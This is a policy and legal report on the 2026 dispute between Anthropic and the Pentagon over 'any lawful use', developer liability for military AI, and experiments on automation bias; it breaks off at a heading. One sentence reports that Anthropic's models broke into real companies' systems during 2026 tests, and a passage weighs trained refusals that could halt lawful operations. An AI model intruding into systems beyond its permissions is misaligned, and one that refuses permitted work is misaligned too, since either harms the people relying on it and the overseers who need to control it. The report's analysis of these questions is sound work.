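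In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended. He said the limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

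When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. The designation would exclude the company from sensitive government work as a danger to national security, even though using the Act would treat it as essential to national security.

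Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. Hours later, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

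### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts. A brief by Anthropic (2026) notes that Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended one designation in March. On 27 August she ruled against the government on most claims, finding that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and denied the company a fair chance to respond. The statute before her defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit that definition.

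Much of Lin's ruling concerns what Anthropic could do to a model in service. Michael had written that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model, or see the military's prompts. Its two restrictions were contractual promises that it had no technical means to enforce. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also pointed out that Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract draft on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, and had written, "I think we are very close here."

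The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. It held, by two votes to one, that the designation was reasonable after Anthropic refused the two uses, and it rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas said Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The court had already shown deference in April, when it declined to suspend the designation during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

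The courts disagreed partly about what the government was punishing. The government's position was that it acted because Anthropic refused contract terms, "Not Its Speech", as the title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) puts it. Lin thought the evidence showed that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. The courts also read different statutes. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the Washington majority for relying on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

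On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic has won against the wider ban but remains shut out of military contracts. Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

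### What other suppliers accepted

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks: SpaceX (which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The stated standard was "lawful operational use". Two months later, Warren complained in a letter to Hegseth that the department had given Congress almost no other details of the contracts.

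It is therefore hard to tell how much the others conceded. Warren, who opposes the clause, asked whether all eight had the same terms, what safeguards covered surveillance and autonomous weapons, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower language than it offered Anthropic. She also asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei had called a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. A supplier's acceptance of "lawful operational use" doesn't show whether it also has separate technical limits.

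### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is about authority. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither the public nor Congress chose Amodei. If each supplier could forbid lawful operations, the limits on an army would depend on which company won a contract. Commanders also need to know before a battle what their equipment will do, because they cannot wait for a company's permission while under attack. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writes of "operational uncertainty" when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses. As an example, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits.

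The fear that a system will stop mid-operation covers two mechanisms: promises in a contract and refusals that the developer trained into the model. A contractual promise cannot stop a deployed model, and the evidence in San Francisco was that Anthropic couldn't either. A trained refusal could, because it is part of the software and takes effect without anyone's approval. The disease agency encountered such refusals. Testers can look for them before deployment, but they will have less time to do so if the armed forces want every new model within 30 days.

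Anthropic argues that the developer knows where its model fails. A buyer sees how a model performs on the buyer's own tests, while the developer has seen it fail in training and across many other uses. But the developer's knowledge also has gaps. Anthropic cannot see what the military does with Claude, and it was surprised when its own models broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026. Those incidents support its caution about autonomous weapons, but they are also a reason not to treat a developer's assurances as conclusive.

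The restriction on autonomous weapons depends more on this knowledge than the restriction on mass surveillance does. Reliability is a technical matter, so the case against autonomous weapons should weaken as models improve and tests confirm the improvement. The objection to mass surveillance is only partly technical. Even a model that never collected more records than it should could be used in ways that Anthropic thinks the law ought to forbid, and whether the law should forbid them is a political question. Thayer accepts that a company may decline to take part, but a company's knowledge of the model gives it no special authority over what the law should be.

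In court, each side made an argument that weakened its own negotiating position. Government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. If so, the Pentagon is poorly placed to decide alone which uses are safe. Anthropic showed that the Pentagon and cloud providers test every new Claude model without Anthropic's supervision. If those tests are good, the Pentagon can find many of the models' weaknesses itself.

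### Whether "any lawful use" defines a use

Of the twelve entries in the counter-drone statement, "any lawful use" includes only the ban on unlawful uses, which applied anyway. It does not specify a task, place, weather, duration or level of operator training. Jamming a drone in fog can be lawful even if the system's cameras are useless in those conditions. The law also does not supply the missing limits for the uses in dispute. As Warren notes, no American law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon regularly buys commercial data that includes personal information about Americans.

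The clause is also circular for weapons. If attackers rely on a model to identify a target, whether the attack is lawful depends partly on how well the model identifies targets in those conditions. Someone therefore has to define and test the use before a lawyer can judge whether it is lawful, but the phrase meant to define the use depends on that judgement.

The clause is a licence term that settles who may choose the uses, and perhaps it was never meant to specify them. A company that sells laptops to an army doesn't list their permitted uses either. On this reading, the clause neither satisfies nor breaks a rule like Singapore's, and compliance depends on how the armed force later writes down the intended uses. The reading is fair, but it doesn't show that the January memorandum meets the rule, because the memorandum doesn't require anyone to write them down.

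### Defining uses task by task

Singapore's principle leaves open who defines a use, so a defence department could define it alone. The department could license a model for anything lawful, then forbid its own staff to use it for any consequential task without an approved statement of the intended use. Each system built on the model would then have its own intended use, although the model would have no single one. The statement for "Summarise maintenance reports, with a mechanic reading the original before any repair" might need half a page. The statement for "Rank targets for a strike" would need limits, tests and approvals at least as detailed as those for the counter-drone system.

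Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose software that could enforce this. The supplier's model only produces analysis. A separate, state-owned layer decides which tasks may reach the model, checks the model's answers against the rules for that task, sends doubtful cases to a person and records the model's version. If a supplier changes its policy or withdraws, the state replaces the model and keeps its rules. The proposal is conceptual, and Wei and Shu are promoting their own framework and report no trials. It would make wider use visible, because a new task would need a new entry in the state's layer. It could not make a weak model competent or remove a refusal that the supplier had trained in, so in those cases the state would have to switch models or negotiate with the supplier.

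The testing is manageable if the list of consequential tasks is short. Suppose there are 50 tasks, each with 300 test cases, and a person needs one minute to grade an answer. Each new model then takes 250 hours of grading, which six people could finish in about a week. If the model failed none of the cases, the failure rate for each task would probably be below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take 1.5 million graded answers, or nearly 150 people working for a month. A department that wants new models within 30 days could meet the first standard for most tasks, but it would have to keep the old model longer for the few where a failure kills someone.

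The department would still need the developer's knowledge, but it can get that without giving the developer a veto. A contract could require the developer to list the tasks on which it has found the model unreliable or has not tested it. The department could overrule an entry, but an official would have to sign the decision and give the evidence for it. How such a warning would affect the developer's own liability is a separate question.

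The harder requirement is that the approving authority be independent within the department. If the office that wants a new use can also approve it, it will widen the statement of intended use to cover whatever people are already doing. The approving authority therefore needs the power to refuse, and its budget should not depend on how much the model is used. Under the January memorandum, by contrast, usage figures guide funding and a board is responsible for removing obstacles.

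This approach would have narrowed the dispute over autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would have had to name a particular weapon, target and place, and then either show by testing that Claude failed rarely enough under those conditions or learn that Anthropic was right. Measuring failure rates could not have settled the dispute over surveillance.

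## What developers owe and when they can be held liable

A contract that requires the developer to list a model's weak points creates one clear duty. Singapore's principles mention two more, testing and documentation, and others follow from making developers responsible for outcomes. The table shows how the developer of the air base's counter-drone system could fail to meet each duty.

| Duty | What a breach could look like |
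|---|---|
| Design for the stated use | The approved use includes light rain, but all the training footage shows clear skies |
| Test within that use | Engineers fly 300 drones on one sunny afternoon and report 300 independent trials |
| Document the work | Nobody can say which footage trained the version now in service |
| Disclose known limits | Engineers know that the model takes gulls for drones at dusk, but the manual omits it |
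| Warn of foreseeable misuse | The company has seen other bases jam in fog and tells the new customer nothing |
| Correct faults after delivery | The company fixes the gull error for a new buyer and leaves the old one with it |

A developer could meet all six duties and still deliver drones that circle. The duties concern conduct, which an inspector can check against records, whereas Singapore's wording concerns outcomes. Read literally, that wording makes a developer responsible for the circling even if the developer did everything in the table. Legal systems differ on this point. In negligence law, liability depends on whether the developer was careless, while under the European Union's new product rules it depends only on whether the product was unsafe.

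### Model makers, integrators and engineers in the unit

Several companies often share the work. The company that trains a general-purpose model may not know which radar will supply the model's data. It can test the model alone and disclose where it fails, but it can't test the model on the gulls at this base. That falls to the integrator, the company or agency that joins the model to the radar, cameras and jammer. Only the integrator is well placed to find problems caused by the combination, and it can't do so efficiently if the model's developer doesn't disclose known weaknesses.

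Engineers who work inside a military unit are harder to classify as developers or users. Suppose a company's engineer sits beside the duty officer and, at the officer's request, lowers the software's confidence threshold for recommending jamming from 90% to 70%. The engineer has modified the system, which is a developer's job, but on a user's instructions. The engineer owes the officer a warning that the old test results no longer apply, and should record who asked for the change. Engineers in this position also see how people actually use the system, which makes it difficult for the company to claim it didn't know about misuse.

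### The government contractor defence

In the United States, an injured person who sues a military developer may face a defence that dates from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter crashed during training and its pilot drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, and argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, although the government's contract required it to open outward. According to the copy of the opinion published by the law firm Hollingsworth LLP (2020), the father also argued that nothing in federal law justified shielding contractors from liability for design defects. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that nobody can sue the government for choosing a helicopter design, and that a jury would overrule that choice if it made the manufacturer pay for the design.

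The defence has three conditions, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) restates:

1. The government approved precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about the dangers they entailed.

A case on FindLaw about a fatal Osprey aircraft crash shows that the third condition covers dangers the supplier knew about and the government did not. The trial court accepted the defence and ruled for the manufacturers without a trial.

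A learned system fits these conditions badly. Suppose the counter-drone system on an American base mistakes the base's own supply drone for an intruder. The duty officer approves the jamming, and the drone falls on a mechanic, who sues the developer. The specification required 99% of recommendations to be correct in listed conditions, but it did not mention the rule the model had learned, which was to recommend jamming any drone with a load slung underneath.

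In *Boyle*, the court used an air conditioner to explain the first condition. If the government specifies the unit's cooling capacity but not its construction, the manufacturer can meet the specification and still comply with state safety law, so it gets no protection. The 99% figure is like the cooling capacity, and the rule about slung loads is like the construction. By this analogy, the developer would have no defence for behaviour that no specification describes.

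The developer would reply that the air force tested this version and accepted a 1% error rate. A lot then depends on how the mechanic frames his claim. If he argues that the error rate was too high, he is challenging a figure the air force chose, and the defence may well succeed. But he could instead argue that the training pictures contained no supply drones and that one day's filming would have fixed this. The developer could have done that filming and still met the contract.

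The conformity condition initially favours the developer, because a system that meets a specification of 99% accuracy still conforms when it errs. The developer loses this advantage if it has since installed a version that the air force never approved. Truly emergent behaviour satisfies the third condition, on warnings, almost automatically, because nobody can disclose a danger that nobody has noticed. Uncomfortably, a developer that missed a danger because it tested too little can satisfy the condition in the same way, although it would still have to satisfy the other two.

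The court also said that the defence would generally not cover a stock model, meaning equipment that the government buys without changes. Many military AI systems start from a model that the company sells to everyone, and a contract for "any lawful use" contains little that resembles a specification. A developer who signs such a contract may therefore lose the defence.

By contrast, the more exactly the government prescribes a feature, the less the developer is liable for it, even if the feature is dangerous. Singapore's principle pairs a defined use with responsibility for both parties, but under *Boyle* the developer can escape liability if the definition also specifies the design. A statement that gives only the weather and the target types would probably not be detailed enough to have that effect.

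### The Vincennes and the people on the receiving end

People whom a weapon hits by mistake have a weaker legal position than the mechanic, who was on the developer's own side. The families of the passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 learned this in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport with both civilian and military traffic. The cruiser carried Aegis, a computerised air-defence system. Its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The victims' families sued the US government for negligence. They also sued several companies involved in building Aegis, alleging that design defects had contributed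 to the mistake.

The claim against the government failed because of the combatant-activities exception. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for many kinds of carelessness, but it excludes claims that arise from combatant activities in time of war. The judges held that the exception covers undeclared wars and applies whether the military acts "carefully or negligently, properly or improperly".

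Private companies do not share the government's immunity, but the court protected them too. It reasoned that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom the military directs force. Aegis may have been meant to protect American sailors, the court said, but "surely" not enemy forces or people associated with them. It added that a jury verdict against the manufacturers would create the duty that Congress had meant to exclude. The case ended there, so the court never examined whether Aegis had a design defect.

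The judges gave three reasons for the exception: first, fear of lawsuits should not make soldiers hesitate in battle; second, it makes little sense to compensate a few victims of negligence when war deliberately harms so many innocent people; and third, few Americans would want to punish service members for acts committed to save their own lives. The first and third reasons concern people under fire, not an engineer who designs a display years before the battle. A little more caution from the engineer would not have made the Vincennes's captain any less bold. Only the second reason applies to manufacturers, and it is the weakest, because the number of uncompensated victims could equally be a reason to compensate more of them.

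One judge noted that the United States paid the passengers' estates but was careful not to admit wrongdoing. The families of people on a civilian bus that a learned model had labelled a troop carrier would probably be in a similar position, in that they might receive a payment but would find it very hard to win a judgment against the developer.

### What Hencely v. Fluor changed

After *Koohi*, other appeals courts extended the exception to contractors who provided services in war zones. The Supreme Court stopped this on 22 April 2026, in a case about a bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative who worked there for a subcontractor of Fluor, built a bomb on the base and detonated it, killing five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army found that Fluor had broken its duty to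 supervise Nayeb and had let him check out tools he did not need for his job.

The lower courts rejected Hencely's suit because Fluor was working under military command in a war zone. The U.S. Supreme Court reinstated it by six votes to three. The majority held that federal law does not block a suit if the military neither ordered nor authorised what the contractor did. *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government told it to do what the plaintiff complains about. The decision also displaced similar tests in other appeals courts, including those in Washington and Philadelphia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat Zone Are Not Preempted*.

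The breaches in the table now matter more for AI developers. A company that installs an untested update against the terms of its contract resembles Fluor. The engineer who lowers the jamming threshold at an officer's request is much better protected than one who does so unasked, so developers have good reason to record who requested a change.

Claims over faulty weapons may also be stronger. In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co* (1993), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, the families of Marines killed in the Gulf War alleged that a manufacturing defect had sent an American missile into the Marines' vehicle. The military had not ordered a defective missile, whatever else it decided in that battle. It also did not mean to direct force against the Marines, so *Koohi*'s main reason hardly applies to them.

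How much of *Koohi* survives is less certain, because the majority in *Hencely* did not mention it. The passengers' families sued the manufacturers over the design of Aegis. If the Navy had not specified the feature at fault, the companies chose that design, and the reasoning in *Hencely* gives them no obvious protection. One can also argue that the families were really challenging the Navy's decision to fire, so their suit would still fail today. The first reading follows *Hencely* more closely, but a court might still hesitate to let enemy civilians sue over a wartime attack.

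Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, predicted that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military for clearing a former Taliban member to work at the base. The parties would then demand sensitive documents and question commanders, and a jury might have to judge wartime policy. A trial over a military AI system would raise the same problems. The developer would blame the duty officer, and both would need logs that the government might prefer to keep secret. These are real drawbacks, but such a trial could also let the same jury judge both the developer's conduct and the user's.

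Within days of the ruling, Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that contractors were expected to rethink their risks and prices. Some may ask the government to cover their liabilities to third parties. The government has sometimes promised to do so, as the Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* (2014) notes. Victims are compensated whether the developer or the government pays, but a developer who knows that taxpayers will pay has less reason to take precautions such as spending a day filming supply drones.

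### The EU's product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) bases liability on a defect in the product instead of the manufacturer's conduct. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI, counts as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. An injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that anybody was careless.

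The directive's preamble deals with surprises directly. If a company builds something that can come to act in unexpected ways, and this hurts someone, the company is still meant to be liable. Several other provisions bear on the duties in the table:

- A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a long list of limits in the manual is no escape.
- Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, such as an operator's lapse of concentration.
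- If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the victim can claim the full amount from either manufacturer.
- Manufacturers stay liable for defects that arise from updates within their control.
- If the law requires a product to keep logs and it lacks the means, courts presume that it is defective.

The directive also provides that a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. An operator's mistake would therefore not reduce what the developer owes, though national law might let the developer recover some of the money from the operator's employer.

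Developers have one relevant defence against liability for emergent behaviour, which is to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The maker of the circling drones would struggle to prove this, since anyone could have simulated six drones together. The maker of a language model might do better with a novel failure, unless the court decides that the defect was the model's known tendency to produce novel failures. Member states may abolish this defence for particular kinds of product.

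The directive probably covers military products because, unlike the EU's AI Act, it contains no exemption for them. It excludes only nuclear accidents already covered by treaty and free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If a French company sells a harbour drone to a European navy and the drone falls on a child on the quay, the family could probably claim compensation. The company would have no defence like the one in *Boyle*. The closest defence in the directive protects a manufacturer whose product is defective because it complied with legal requirements, and a navy's purchase specification is probably not a legal requirement.

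But the directive applies only to products commercially supplied or first used within the Union. It would not cover a drone that the same company sells only to Singapore, and it probably would not cover one that a defence ministry's laboratory builds for the ministry's own forces. The safety the public may expect is also easy to define for a surveillance drone overhead but harder to define for a missile, which is supposed to kill people. A court would have to decide what safety the public may expect for those the missile was not supposed to kill. A victim in a foreign war would also have to persuade a European court to hear the case and apply European law.

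### When the developer is a state agency

In Singapore the integrator may be DSTA, the defence technology agency, so the harbour collision at the start of this report could lead to a claim against the state as both integrator and operator. Under the *Government Proceedings Act 1956* (Singapore Statutes Online), the government is liable for its officers' wrongful acts much as a private person is for an agent's. The fisherman could rely on that rule, but the government has two possible responses. First, the Act bars most suits over things done "in exercise of the public duties of the Government". Its examples include roads, schools and drains but not defence, so the fisherman could dispute whether a naval patrol is covered. Second, the President can certify that an act was necessary for defending the nation or training its forces, and a court must accept the certificate as conclusive on that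 point.

A sailor injured on the patrol boat is in a worse position. The sailor cannot sue the government for negligence if the condition of military equipment caused the injury and the finance minister certifies that the injury counts as service-related for the purposes of an award. In a case before the Singapore High Court (2000), a soldier had sued the defence ministry for failing to provide a safe system of work. The ministry's top civil servant had issued three certificates, one about equipment or supplies, and a court official had struck out the claim because of them. The ministry (MINDEF, 2017) defends the immunity as letting personnel train and do their duties without fear of litigation. It adds that civilians can still sue and prosecutors can still bring charges.

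DSTA itself is less clearly protected. The *Defence Science and Technology Agency Act 2000* sets it up with its own board. The immunity against sailors' claims mentions the government and its officers but not such agencies, so a sailor's lawyer could argue that DSTA is open to suit. A section that Legal Wires quotes protects the agency's engineers from suit if they acted in good faith. The private company that supplied the camera has neither protection.

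A sailor hurt by a faulty drone would therefore probably sue the company first, even if DSTA's engineers had made the mistake. If DSTA lost a case, the damages would come from public money. An inspector with access to the test records is likely to give a state developer a stronger incentive than any court would.

### Why prosecutors would struggle to convict a programmer

Criminal law applies to individuals, whoever employs them. A programmer who deliberately writes software to target civilians could clearly be guilty of a war crime. Cases of carelessness are harder. Marta Bo, an international lawyer who has written about the programmers of autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, argues that programmers can control a system's behaviour through their design work, and that this control can make them a legally relevant cause of what the system later does, even though another person launches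 it.

Causing harm is not enough to make someone criminally liable. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which neither Singapore nor the United States has joined, generally requires intent and knowledge. A person must mean to bring about a consequence or be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have interpreted this awareness as requiring something close to certainty. For attacks on civilians, the Yugoslavia tribunal also accepted recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk.

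Statistics complicate the matter. Suppose a programmer knows that a targeting model wrongly labels 1% of civilian vehicles as military, and expects it to assess 1,000 of them. The chance of at least one such mistake is

$$1-0.99^{1000}\approx 0.99996$$

The programmer can be practically certain that the model will mislabel some civilian vehicle without knowing which one. A prosecutor could argue that this certainty amounts to knowledge. The defence would answer that the crime is directing an attack at civilians, and that neither the programmer nor the operator was trying to do so. The defence has the stronger argument under the present wording. Every army knows that some of its attacks will hit the wrong people, and the law does not treat that general knowledge as an intention to attack them.

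Prosecutors could instead charge the programmer with assisting the operator's crime, but if the operator honestly mistook the bus for a troop carrier, the operator may not have committed one. Ordinary offences under national law are more promising. A manager who falsified test results to win a contract could be charged with fraud, and prosecutors would not need to prove what happened in the battle.

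### Uses that developers could foresee

A person may deserve blame even if no court would convict them. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, ask what developers of civilian AI owe when armed forces or militias adopt their products. They leave out companies that build for the military from the start, whose case is easier because they intend a military use.

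Trusilo and Danks argue that responsibility depends on what a person could reasonably have foreseen. If a secret machine kills a stranger whenever someone takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds, the person breathing causes the death but isn't to blame. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head can't escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land. Trusilo and Danks consider military use of civilian AI foreseeable, like the harm from the rock. Ukraine has used commercial facial recognition to identify Russian infiltrators, and the defence company Palantir built a demonstration of a battlefield assistant on an open language model that showed no sign of having been designed for war. Because such examples make military use foreseeable, they argue, developers who never intended it still bear some responsibility for it unless they take steps to make it less likely.

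Developers could object that customers choose how to use a product, and that nobody blames a hammer manufacturer for a murder. Trusilo and Danks answer that AI differs from earlier technologies because it improves so many others at once, from missile design to the analysis of sensor data. That means the possible harm is large, but it doesn't establish whose fault the harm is, since hammers also have many uses and we don't blame their manufacturers.

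Foreseeability has to be more specific to make a developer responsible for a particular strike. A developer can foresee that some army will use its model to pick targets, and perhaps that the model will do so badly in a language the developer never tested. It cannot foresee that a particular officer will rely on the model for a particular building on a particular night. Foreseeing the general risk supports general duties, such as testing the model on military tasks and publishing the results. The officer, who knows the building and can ask for a second source, is answerable for the choice to strike it. A developer accused of causing the strike can reasonably point to the customer's choice, but that choice is a poor excuse for having withheld a known weakness that made the strike look safe.

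The reply is also weaker for a supplier that agrees to "any lawful use". That supplier has sold permission for military uses as well as failing to prevent them, so it can hardly be surprised when the customer acts on that permission.

Trusilo and Danks suggest three precautions that could reduce a developer's responsibility. The first is a test in which panels of novices and experts try to plan operations with the model, so that the developer learns how much it adds to an untrained person's abilities. The second is a hidden mark in the model's internal numbers that would let an investigator trace a misused copy to its source. The third is monitoring for conflict-related use, with a government-led system for reporting it.

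Developers could begin the testing before any sale, but the other measures have gaps. Investigators can read the hidden mark only if they obtain the model, and a developer cannot monitor copies that run on someone else's computers. For example, Anthropic showed in court that it cannot see the military's prompts. If a developer cannot see how a model is used after delivery, most of what it can do about foreseeable misuse has to happen before then, including deciding whether to sell.

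## What commanders, operators and states owe

After delivery, the armed force decides where to use a system, who operates it and what to do with its advice. An operator makes few of these decisions, a commander makes more, and the state decides whether to have the system. Criminal courts judge operators and commanders as individuals, but a state can be responsible for an attack even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

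### Operators and the approved use

At the air base with the counter-drone system, an operator who notices fog rolling in should tell the duty officer that conditions are outside the approved use, and should not urge jamming on the basis of the software's output. The operator can do this only if someone has explained the visibility limit and the screen shows the current visibility.

When a system is used as approved, an operator's main duty is to question its output. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives the example of security staff whose software flags an unarmed person as a threat. Someone looks at the video, sees no weapon, and takes no action. Human approval works as a check only when the person has, as here, a separate source of information, enough time to look at it and the authority to say no.

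Wood and Rebera also suggest treating judgement as a finite resource. If a proper check takes ten minutes, one operator can make at most 48 in an eight-hour shift, and the last few will probably be worse than the first. A commander who expects 200 checks per shift is in effect telling the operator not to do them properly.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. People may act on a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Writers on targeting software have mostly worried about automation bias, but until recently they had little evidence from soldiers.

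Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point. Each cadet looked at ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most trials, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then gave advice that was randomly right or wrong, and the cadet could change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

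On the easier images, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and civilians did so in 9.0%. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

Kahn and colleagues also found that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. These rates look too high, because if about half the advice was right, as random assignment implies, the cadets would have rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. Many had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

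The cadets switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they said it was still in testing (4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust, and in service it might be. In the experiment, though, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A supplier that exaggerated its testing would probably mislead the cadets more than the civilians.

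A larger study, *Black Box Warfare*, gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of its three authors, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians were likely to suffer. More detailed information removed the difference. The team found no automation bias.

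That result compares two sources of advice, and soldiers can trust both too much. If they approve too many of the officers' recommendations, they may also approve too many of the software's, even if they approve slightly fewer of those. Removing the difference is an improvement only if the recommendations deserved approval.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Australia in which trainee officers acted as gunners protecting a patrol. The trainees watched clips of a stranger approaching and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had correct AI labels on the screen, some had wrong labels and some had none. The labels had no significant effect on the 54 trainees who saw clear footage or on another 27 who saw blurred footage, though 27 is too few to rule out a moderate effect.

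The object the stranger carried mattered far more. In one set of clear clips, the researchers estimated a 94% chance of a correct decision when a man in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32% when he held an oddly shaped camera, so trainees would usually have shot the man with the camera. Accurate labels did not measurably help.

None of these studies suggests that soldiers simply do what the machine recommends, but none reproduced a long shift with a system that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues note that, in earlier research, people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate. A cadet who sees ten aircraft in a few minutes has little time to become complacent, unlike an operator who has seen 2,000 correct labels. The West Point experiment also did not test whether people miss a threat when no alarm sounds.

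An operator's trust may also come from orders. According to early press reports, Israeli operators had only seconds to assess people whom a system called Lavender had identified as targets in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, retraining operators would not have changed much. When an operator follows a procedure that puts too much trust in software, the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedure, and the operator is not showing automation bias.

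### What commanders must do before an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as is feasible. They must cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the expected civilian harm excessive. States outside the Protocol widely accept the core of these duties as customary law. In its discussion of decision-support systems, the ICRC refers to the duty to take all feasible precautions. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, stresses that the law gives these tasks to people, and objects to the phrase "AI decision-making" because it suggests that software could take them over.

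Suppose a brigade has armed drones that search a set area and strike armoured vehicles without further instructions. They are approved for use in open country in daylight, and in 400 trials under those conditions they never struck the wrong kind of vehicle. Scouts report tanks in a field at noon. The commander checks the map for farms, looks at a fresh aerial picture, limits the search to ten minutes and sends one drone. It destroys a combine harvester and kills the driver. From above, the harvester's unloading pipe looked like a gun barrel.

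The commander seems to have done what was feasible. The conclusion would be different if a crew with a good view of the field had been available to attack the tanks instead, because choosing a weapon is itself a precaution. What is feasible also depends on how much time there is. If software identifies a warehouse as an arms depot and the warehouse will still be there tomorrow, a commander can wait for a second source, but there may be no time to do so if the target is a rocket launcher about to fire.

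### Why there may be no crime

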